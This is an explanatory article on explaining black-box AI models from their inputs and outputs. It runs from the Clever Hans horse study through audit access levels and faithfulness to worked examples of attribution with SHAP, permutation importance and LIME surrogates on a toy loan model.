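# Explaining black-box AI from its inputs and outputs, with a human reviewer in the loop

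## What it means to explain a model from the outside

Black-box explanation means explaining the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system using only its inputs and outputs. An investigator changes part of the input, observes whether the output changes, and infers from the pattern what the system relies on. In many settings, a person also checks each result before it takes effect. People use these methods because they often cannot see inside the systems that score loan applications, classify X-rays or write text, or can see inside but understand little of what they find. The reasoning behind the methods is older than computers. Psychologists in Berlin used it in a well-known study of a horse in 1904.

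### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse whose owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. He appeared to add, work with fractions, read words and know the calendar. He also gave right answers to strangers while von Osten was away, which made simple fraud hard to believe. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched Hans and unanimously declared that they had found no trace of signalling. Stumpf then began a longer investigation. His colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments and described them in *Clever Hans* (1911).

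Pfungst began by varying what the questioner knew. He held up cards with numerals on them, and in some trials the questioner could see the card, while in others only the horse could. He alternated the two kinds of trial so that a run of failures couldn't be blamed on a tired or sulky horse. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the totals.

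Hans needed something from the people around him. To find out which sense he used to detect it, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans gave the right answer in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst classed another 11 trials as undecided because Hans tore at his lines to get a look. Earlier attempts to test this had gone wrong. Von Osten's own blinders were too small, so the horse could probably see around them, and a Berlin newspaper reported that Hans answered correctly with his eyes covered.

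Pfungst found the signal by watching the questioners closely. After asking a question, a person leaned forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the person relaxed and their head rose almost imperceptibly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the same movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and got 20 taps. The movements worked even when he asked no question.

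None of the questioners had meant to help. Pfungst himself had given the signals for some time before he discovered them. Later, in the laboratory, he played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people concentrated on numbers, and 23 of them made the same kind of involuntary movement without knowing what he was looking for. He judged it highly improbable that von Osten had trained the horse to respond to cues. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a question spoken only inwardly, and had tested this by blocking the supposed sound waves. In 20 trials with the path blocked, 95% of the answers were wrong; in 28 with it open, none were. Pfungst repeated the trials and got correct answers with the path blocked, and others without even thinking the question. Von Osten was sincere, but he very likely got the result he expected because the horse was responding partly to him.

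Pfungst studied Hans entirely from the outside, by changing the circumstances and counting taps. AI researchers have adopted both his method and the horse's name. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) defines the Clever Hans effect as a system performing well by exploiting features that correlate with the right answers in its data but have nothing to do with the intended task. The standard example, which *Model Science* (2025) recounts, is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs. A test like Pfungst's exposed a similar problem in medicine. Researchers covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that certain models still classified COVID-19 just as well, which suggests that those models had been using something other than signs of disease.

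### Why a system is a black box

A model here is a computer program trained on examples to turn an input into an output. It might take a loan application and return a score, or take a photograph and return the word "horse". A language model takes text, called a prompt, and produces more text a small piece at a time. A modern model contains a huge number of weights, which are numerical settings fixed by training. For each new input, the model also computes intermediate values called activations.

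Outsiders may be unable to inspect such a system because its owner keeps it secret. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) observes that the most powerful generative models run on their providers' machines, and that outsiders can only send queries and read the outputs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes the growing secrecy to competition, but notes that some developers, such as those of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, publish at least some of the details.

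Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and inspect every weight, but the weights are a very long list of unlabeled numbers. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* concentrates on black-box methods partly because they apply to every model and because internal information is hard to use even when it is available. A contract or law can provide access to a model's internals, but making them understandable requires a different remedy.

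Investigators can have different levels of access to a model, and the usual terms for these levels come from software testing and computer security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets them out as follows.

| Level of access | What the investigator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs, send them to the system and see the outputs |
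| Grey-box | Also see limited internal information, such as some activations or the probabilities behind each piece of generated text |
| White-box | Inspect and alter everything inside, including weights and activations, and train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Study how people built and deployed the system: its training data, source code, documentation and internal test results |

The last row differs from the others because it concerns information about the system and its makers, rather than access to the model. A regulator might hold all the paperwork without having any access to the model, while a hobbyist who has downloaded the weights may know almost nothing about the training data. For the same reason, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access and information as separate scales in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.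 Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on the model through a controlled interface but cannot copy its weights.

Grey-box is the loosest of these terms. Casper and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of the internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, uses it to mean access to the logs, the prompts and the records of the system's actions, but not to the internals. The typical investigator with this level of access is a company that has bought another company's model. It is also unclear how to classify access to the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that many language models write before an answer. Charnock and colleagues allow black-box access to include it, which seems right as long as the provider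 displays it, because an observer can then read it as output without seeing any of the computation that produced it.

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of the leading models often get little more than black-box access. Whether that is enough for an audit is disputed.

### Behaviour and process

Someone puzzled by a model may want to know what it does, which parts of the input its output depends on, or what steps it takes from input to output. People easily confuse these questions, and the case of Hans shows how they differ. Under ordinary conditions, Hans nearly always tapped the right number, and the thirteen men who came to watch him had excellent evidence of this. It took tests with unread cards and blinders to discover that his tapping depended on seeing a person who knew the answer. Pfungst could only guess how the horse's eye and brain detected a tiny head movement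 and made him stop tapping. He suggested an explanation based on the structure of the retina, but had no experiment to support it.

The second and third questions need different kinds of answer. A behavioural explanation is a claim about which input features change the output, and we test it by changing those features. A process explanation is a claim about the steps inside the model that turned the input into the output.

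*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses as a benchmark an experiment that shows what it takes to support the latter kind of claim. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The researchers suspected that the model had first arrived at "Texas", and they had found an internal feature, a recognisable pattern in the activations, that seemed to stand for Texas. They suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". This check could have exposed the explanation as wrong if the model had not used "Texas" as an intermediate step.

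The experiment would not have been possible with black-box access. An outsider could have replaced "Dallas" in the prompt with a Californian city and perhaps also got "Sacramento", but that would show only that the answer depends on the city. A model that had memorised a list of cities and their state capitals would give the same answer.

White-box evidence also has limits. The readable features came from a second network that Lindsey and colleagues' group had trained to imitate the original model, so the account of the steps partly describes the imitation. Šekrst and Geld point out that the changed answer came from the original model, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. The work also took a lot of human effort for a single prompt, and people use commercial models billions of times a day.

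Most everyday explanations of AI decisions are post-hoc, meaning that someone constructs them after training without changing the model. Lin's practical guide, *How can we provide post-hoc explanations for black-box AI models?*, takes as its first example giving an applicant a valid reason for a refused bank loan. Lin contrasts post-hoc explanations with those that come with a "glass-box" model. In a simple linear formula, for example, the coefficients show exactly what each input contributes. Analyzing a black box from its inputs and outputs gives an approximation, which Lin warns may vary from one run to the next or when the input data change slightly.

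### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore insist on separating plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Faithfulness can also be taken a little more broadly to mean being true to what produced the output. A plain claim about behaviour, such as "the postcode made the difference", can then be faithful or unfaithful, just as an account of inner steps can. Von Osten's theory of inward speech was false, but it was plausible because it fitted the acute hearing of horses and came with an experiment.

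Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because it makes the judge trust the prediction more than is warranted.

That judge is a human in the loop, or reviewer, a person who checks a system's output before it takes effect and can accept it, change it or stop it. A loan officer who reads a model's recommendation before the decision letter goes out is another example. Someone who only learns of the decision afterwards is not in the loop in this sense. The information reviewers see and the extent of their powers vary between settings.

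Jacovi and Goldberg argue that reviewers cannot vouch for a model's explanations. People who understood the model well enough to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would not need the explanation, so when researchers ask people to rate explanations, they measure plausibility. Testing whether people do better work with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that is supposed to highlight the words that drove its answer, but instead highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights always misstated what the model had relied on.

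Nobody has a direct test of faithfulness, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful everywhere and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and inputs.

### A toy lender

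These difficulties ease when a model is small enough to read in full, because anyone can then hold an explanation up against the truth. Consider a lender whose model looks at three yes/no features of an applicant, each counting as 1 for yes and 0 for no: high income (I), low debt (D) and a favoured postcode (P). It computes

score = 0.1 + 0.3I + 0.2D + 0.3(I × P)

and approves the loan if the score is 0.5 or above. The product I × P equals 1 only for an applicant who has both a high income and a favoured postcode. An applicant with a high income, high debt and a favoured postcode, for instance, scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.7. A person holding the formula has white-box access to this lender. A person who can only submit applications and read the scores that come back has black-box access, and after eight applications would possess the following table.

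| High income (I) | Low debt (D) | Favoured postcode (P) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve |

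## Measuring which inputs matter

Suppose an applicant to the toy lender has a high income, low debt and a favoured postcode (I = D = P = 1). The score is 0.9, and the applicant wants to know how much each feature contributed to it. A number that expresses a feature's contribution to an output is called an attribution. Anyone with black-box access can calculate attributions by submitting altered copies of the application, but different methods of doing this give different results, even for a model with three inputs and a one-line formula.

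### Removing one feature

The most direct method is to remove a feature and measure how far the score falls. The lender needs a value for every feature, so removing one means replacing the applicant's value with one from a set of replacement values, called the baseline. A baseline of all zeros stands for an applicant with a low income, high debt and an ordinary postcode. Replacing only the high income lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, replacing only the low debt lowers it to 0.7, and replacing only the favoured postcode lowers it to 0.6. The attributions are therefore 0.6 for income, 0.2 for debt and 0.3 for postcode.

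These add up to 1.1, but the difference between the applicant and the baseline is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The extra 0.3 comes from the term 0.3(I × P). Removing either income or postcode eliminates this term, so the method counts it twice. The method can also undercount. If a lender accepts either a payslip or a tax return as proof of income, and an applicant has sent both, removing one document changes nothing. Both documents get an attribution of zero, even though the application would fail if both were missing.

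The method needs only one query for the original input and one for each feature. Each number is easy to interpret, and anyone can check it by repeating the query. The researchers who covered the lungs in chest X-rays used this kind of test.

### Shuffling a feature across a dataset

Removal explains a single output. To find out what a model relies on across a whole dataset, researchers often use permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. They take a set of cases with known right answers and measure the model's average error. Then they shuffle one column, so that each applicant gets, say, some other applicant's postcode, and measure the error again:

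importance of a feature = average error with its column shuffled − average error with the original data

Suppose the eight kinds of applicant in the lender's table are equally common, the lender's scores are exactly right, and the error is the squared difference from the right score. In a large dataset, shuffling changes a feature's value for about half the applicants. Shuffling income raises the average error by 0.1125, compared with 0.0225 for postcode and 0.02 for debt.

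Shuffling can mislead when features are correlated. High incomes and favoured postcodes tend to go together, for example, and shuffling either one creates unlikely combinations. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of children who are retired and people who finished high school before they were born. The model was not trained on cases like these, so its outputs for them are extrapolations, and the measured importance depends partly on how it extrapolates. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) tests this on data from a linear formula with ten features, two of them correlated, for which the correct ranking is known. It concludes that permutation measures mislead when flexible learning methods are used on correlated features.

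Borgonovo and colleagues propose a more careful shuffle. One version predicts a feature from all the others and shuffles only the part that the others fail to predict, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. They prove that the resulting cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between features is Gaussian. But the importance score then measures only the information a feature carries beyond the others. If income predicted postcode perfectly, postcode would score zero even if the model used it heavily.

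### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members when some of them are worth more together than apart. For attribution, the features are the team and the score is the winnings. Start from the baseline and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score rises at each step. The rise depends on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. The Shapley value of feature i is

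φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. Here d is the number of features, and |S| is the number in the set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values, so the second bracket is the change from adding feature i to those already present. The first bracket is a weight. There are d! orders in all, and the weight is the fraction of them in which exactly the members of S come before i.

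For the postcode, the calculation has four lines.

| Already switched on (S) | Weight | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Income | 1/6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Low debt | 1/6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Income and low debt | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The weighted average for postcode is 0.3/6 + 0.3/3 = 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.45 for income and 0.20 for debt, and the three values add up to 0.8. Income and postcode each get half of the 0.3 that depends on both.

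The postcode's effect can thus be 0, 0.15 or 0.3. The baseline applicant, who has a low income, would gain nothing from a favoured postcode, but the applicant being explained would lose 0.3 without it. The Shapley value, 0.15, is the average of the two. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) call 0 the pure effect, 0.15 the partial effect and 0.3 the full effect, and use the distinction to sort many existing methods.

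| Feature | Switched on alone (pure) | Shapley value (partial) | Removed from the full application (full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Low debt | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Favoured postcode | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.1 |

Shapley values became popular in machine learning through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They list three properties that attributions should have. The attributions should add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output when all features are absent. A feature that is absent from the input should get zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation, its attribution should not fall. For a given way of treating absent features, only Shapley values have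 all three properties.

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the features, and a model with d features has 2^d subsets. The toy lender needs 8 queries, but a model with 20 features needs about a million and one with 30 needs about a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects to find a fast exact method that works for every model.

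Sampling reduces the number of queries needed. An investigator can draw a random order, switch the features on in that order and record each change. This takes d + 1 queries and yields one estimate for every feature, so a thousand random orders of 30 features take about 31,000 queries instead of a billion. The estimates have random error, which halves each time the number of orders quadruples. Lundberg and Lee's method, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear formula to the outputs for a sample of subsets. They proved that the coefficients are the Shapley values if the weights take a certain form, which gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets. With ten features, a subset of one feature counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews these methods along with faster ones for particular types of model. The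 faster ones use the model's structure, which someone with only black-box access cannot see.

### The choice of baseline

Every number so far depends on the all-zero baseline. Suppose the applicant instead asks why a neighbour with a high income, high debt and an ordinary postcode was refused with a score of 0.4. With the neighbour as the baseline, income gets an attribution of 0, debt 0.2 and postcode 0.3. The postcode is now the most important feature instead of the least, although neither the lender nor the applicant has changed.

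SHAP usually averages over a background set of cases rather than using a single baseline. If the background consists of the eight kinds of applicant in equal numbers, the average score is 0.425, and the attributions are 0.2625 for income, 0.1125 for postcode and 0.1 for debt, which gives a third ranking. The attributions also depend on which output is explained. An outsider who sees only the decision, and counts approval as 1 and refusal as 0, would get 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for debt and postcode against the all-zero baseline. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that uniqueness results like Lundberg and Lee's still leave many different Shapley values to choose from.

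Correlated features make the choice harder. The interventional approach replaces absent features with values from the background set regardless of the remaining features, so it tests the model on the same impossible people as shuffling does. The conditional approach uses only replacements that are realistic given the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent.

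The conditional approach can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose each application also records whether the applicant owns a home. The lender's formula doesn't use this, but in the data the homeowners are exactly the people with high incomes. Learning that someone owns a home then raises the expected score as much as learning that they have a high income. With the same eight equally common kinds of applicant, home ownership and income each get a conditional Shapley value of 0.125. The interventional approach correctly gives home ownership zero. Merrick and Taly (2019) also found, in *The Explanation Game*, that SHAP could give substantial credit to a feature that the model did not use.

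*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a conflict between being true to the model and being true to the data. The value of 0.125 is a false alarm for someone investigating whether the lender uses home ownership, but it is informative for someone studying what a record of home ownership reveals about a person's likely score. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, but their practical methods simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, so the software often produces interventional values. An outsider may have little choice but to use interventional values anyway, because conditional values require knowing how features occur together among real applicants, and querying the lender does not provide that information.

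### Why attributions can fail to predict a change

Consider a second lender with the formula

score = 0.1 + 0.45I + 0.2D + 0.15P

This lender gives the applicant the same score as the original lender, 0.9, and the same three Shapley values against the all-zero baseline. But losing the favoured postcode would lower the applicant's score by 0.15 with this lender and by 0.3 with the original one. The applicant cannot tell from the attributions alone which lender they are dealing with.

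*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how serious this loss of information can be. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that needs more than black-box access because it uses the model's gradients.

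The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can be varied over some interval around its present value, and that the baseline includes some cases outside that interval. The second is that the model comes from a family rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

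The attribution might be used to choose between two possible behaviours near the applicant, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls with it. Any rule for making that choice has a rate of correct answers for each behaviour, measured on the model with that behaviour where the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two rates cannot add up to more than 1, a total that a coin toss already reaches by being right half the time for each behaviour.

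To see why, suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone. A person earning 50,000 scores 0.6 and the average over the baseline is 0.4, so completeness forces the attribution for income to be 0.2. Now suppose the scores around 50,000 fall with income instead of rising, while the score at 50,000 itself stays the same. This may shift the average slightly, but adjusting the scores of people who earn far more or far less will bring it back to 0.4. The attribution is still 0.2, even though a small pay rise now lowers the applicant's score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because when a model uses only one feature, the others must get zero.

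This is a worst-case result about a large family of models, and a user who knows more about the model can do better. For instance, if the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover the toy lender, because its features take only two values. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. They proved that for a very simple family of curves with one randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

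Their experiments suggest that ordinary trained models have the same problem. They used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random starting points, and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To measure how the output actually depended on a feature, they made 20 copies of each example with that feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range, and ran the model on them. They then checked whether the attributions could predict which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

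SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, including plain gradients and LIME (which fits a simple model around one input), sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for local slopes to be informative.

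Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about it. To find out whether small changes in a feature affect the output, an investigator can try small random changes and see. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, a model that responds noticeably at one point must also respond at nearby points, so random trials soon detect it. By their formula, if the limit is one unit of output per unit of input, five queries catch over 90% of cases where a 5% change in a single feature changes the output by 1%, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, and reaches roughly 20,000 for the ten pixels of a watermark. SHAP can also take many queries. For the tables, Bilodeau and colleagues estimated it with 100 background samples and 500 samples of feature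 subsets, which comes to 50,000 queries per explanation if each subset is paired with each background sample.

### Correlated features and retraining

Developers retrain models regularly, and an explanation may no longer hold afterwards, even if the data stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can simultaneously match the attributions of each trained model, stay the same across retrained models and order every pair of features.

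If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another may produce an equally good model that relies mostly on the second. A fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other must then be wrong about one of the models. The proof requires that such pairs of models exist, and Caraker and colleagues show that they do for common training methods when the features play symmetrical roles.

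When two inputs are correlated, their order of importance can change each time the model is retrained. In one study, two measurements of cell nuclei from a well-known breast cancer dataset, with a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48% across training runs, where 50% would mean that their order was random. The same study also covered 77 public datasets, with 20 models trained on each. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the runs. Among datasets with 20 or more inputs, the figure was 93%.

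Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender by generating 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and training 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. Correlation alone does not cause this instability. In a real set of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated but none was unstable, because one feature in each pair mattered clearly more than the other. For example, the applicant's age contributed three times as much as the length of their credit history.

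Some of the measured instability comes from the experimental design. In the main breast cancer experiment, each run also used a different split between training and test data, and 37% of feature pairs were unstable. With a fixed split, the figure fell to 23%. Sampling error in SHAP seems to cause less instability than retraining does. When Caraker and colleagues kept one neural network fixed and recomputed its attributions with different background samples, 11% of pairs were unstable, compared with 87% when they retrained the network. The survey used a standard benchmark collection, which may not resemble the data that companies use.

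They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where the order remains unclear. In their synthetic data, this reduced the flip rate to below 1%. The two breast cancer measurements still had a flip rate of about 30% when attributions were averaged over 25 models. An outsider could not use this remedy, because it requires the training data and the ability to train new models.

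The result also does not settle whether any single explanation is wrong. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. If a lender used one fixed model to refuse an applicant, an explanation of that model can be accurate even if next month's model would lead to a different explanation. The instability matters when someone treats the ranking as a fact about borrowers, or about the lender's models in general.

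### Attributions as answers to a narrower question

The best defence of attributions is that they are summaries, and a summary can be correct without answering every question. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that an explanation is a statistic of a complicated function, much as an average is a statistic of a dataset. An average is still correct though it leaves out the spread, but using any statistic without working out which question it answers is a mistake. The toy lender's 0.15 for postcode is exactly the average rise in the score when the postcode is switched on, starting from the all-zero applicant and giving equal weight to every order in which the inputs can be switched on. It is the wrong answer to other questions, such as how much the applicant's score would fall if they moved house.

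Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% used the attributions to draw conclusions about the data rather than the model. In simulations where the true relationships were linear and known, the two methods often got even the direction of an effect wrong.

For SHAP, part of the reason can be seen in a linear model with independent features, where a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. If a lender's model favors higher income, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative attribution for it, which could easily be misread as meaning that higher income counts against people. Dividing by the difference from the average recovers the weight here. Ragodos and colleagues found that such corrections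 helped but did not solve the problem, and recommend using attributions to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and propose that researchers report the choices behind their numbers, including the baseline and how they treat absent features. Those details let a reader tell what an attribution measures. Sometimes a single query is enough, without an attribution. For example, the toy lender's applicant can check whether they would still have got the loan with an ordinary postcode by resubmitting the application with P = 0. The score is 0.6, which is still an approval.

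## Fitting a simpler model to the answers

A single query shows how a black box responds to only one input. To describe its behavior more generally, an investigator can fit a surrogate, which is a readable model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, that imitates the black box. The investigator generates inputs, records the black box's output for each one, and trains the surrogate on the pairs. A surrogate for a lender's model, for example, learns only from that model's outputs, including its mistakes, and not from the repayment records used to train the lender's model.

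### LIME

The best-known surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025). LIME explains one output at a time, assuming that even a complicated model may behave simply near any particular input.

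1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many copies of the input with randomly chosen parts removed or greyed out.
3. Send every copy to the black box and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear formula with only a few terms to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

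In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. Here f(z) is the black box's output and g(z) is the surrogate's. The weight is π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The last term, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use a strict one for text: it is zero if the formula has at most K words and infinite if it has more. In their simulated experiments K was 10, and each explanation took 15,000 altered copies.

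The choice of parts limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of patches can explain the label.

### Surrogates for the whole model

A global surrogate, often a decision tree, imitates the black box across all inputs instead of around one. An outsider who has seen the toy lender's eight decisions could fit a tree that refuses everyone with a low income, approves those with a high income and low debt, and approves the remaining applicants only if they have a favoured postcode. This tree reproduces every decision. Another tree of the same size that tests postcode before debt does too, so an outsider can't learn anything about the lender from the order of the tests.

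Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the black box. For decisions, it is usually the share of inputs on which the two agree. For scores, a common measure is the share of the variance that the surrogate explains:

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between surrogate and black box) / (variance of the black box's scores)

Investigators should measure fidelity on inputs not used for fitting, because a flexible surrogate can memorise the input-output pairs it was fitted to. For a local surrogate, they must also decide how far from the original input to measure. *LIMEtree* (2020) describes measuring error on LIME's own altered copies of the input, while *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measures agreement within a fixed radius of the input.

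Now suppose the outsider fits an additive formula to the lender's eight scores, giving each case equal weight. The best possible fit is

surrogate score = 0.025 + 0.45I + 0.20D + 0.15P

The formula misses every score by exactly 0.075, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The average squared error is 0.0056 and the variance of the true scores is 0.0719, so it explains about 92% of the variance. With the same threshold of 0.5, the formula also matches all eight decisions.

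Yet the formula misrepresents how the lender scores applicants. A favoured postcode adds 0.3 to the lender's score for an applicant with a high income and nothing for one with a low income, but the formula adds 0.15 for both. A refused applicant with a low income could wrongly conclude from the formula that an ordinary postcode had counted against them.

More data would not help, since the outsider already has every possible case. An additive formula cannot express that one feature matters only in the presence of another. The formula also fits low-income applicants much worse than its overall fidelity suggests, explaining only 44% of the variance among them. Two queries would expose the error, because a low-income applicant with high debt scores 0.1 with either postcode. A surrogate with high fidelity predicts the outputs well but can still be wrong about what matters.

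### The choice of neighbourhood

A local surrogate can avoid this error if its neighbourhood is narrow enough. Suppose two applicants both have low debt and a favoured postcode, but one has a high income and the other a low income. For each applicant, we make altered copies by flipping features, then fit an additive formula with no penalty, using LIME's weights with d² as the number of flipped features. The coefficient for postcode depends on the width σ.

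| Width of the neighbourhood | Postcode coefficient, high-income applicant | Postcode coefficient, low-income applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (all cases count equally) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| σ = 1 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| True effect of changing the postcode | 0.30 | 0 |

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that LIME's surrogate can degenerate as the width approaches zero. In the toy example, at σ = 0.25 a copy with one flipped feature has about a ten-millionth of the original's weight. Almost any penalty on coefficient size would then outweigh the data and push the coefficients towards zero.

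LIME's default width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, whatever model is being explained. The right width depends on how sharply the model's behaviour changes near the input, which an outsider does not know in advance. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of width as unsettled. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. When they halved LIME's width, 20% of the coefficients changed sign, so features that had seemed to help an applicant now seemed to hurt, or the reverse.

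Explanations also change between runs with identical settings, because LIME draws its copies at random. *Green LIME* calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. In *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, Slack (2022) shows one input for which 200 and 2,000 altered copies produce visibly different explanations. More queries reduce this random error, but they cannot determine which width to use. A developer can also build a model so that its surrogate looks harmless.

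### Tests on models with known workings

Researchers can test surrogates on models simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained small decision trees and logistic regressions to classify book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that the models used. But the test was fairly easy because these models resemble LIME's own short formulas.

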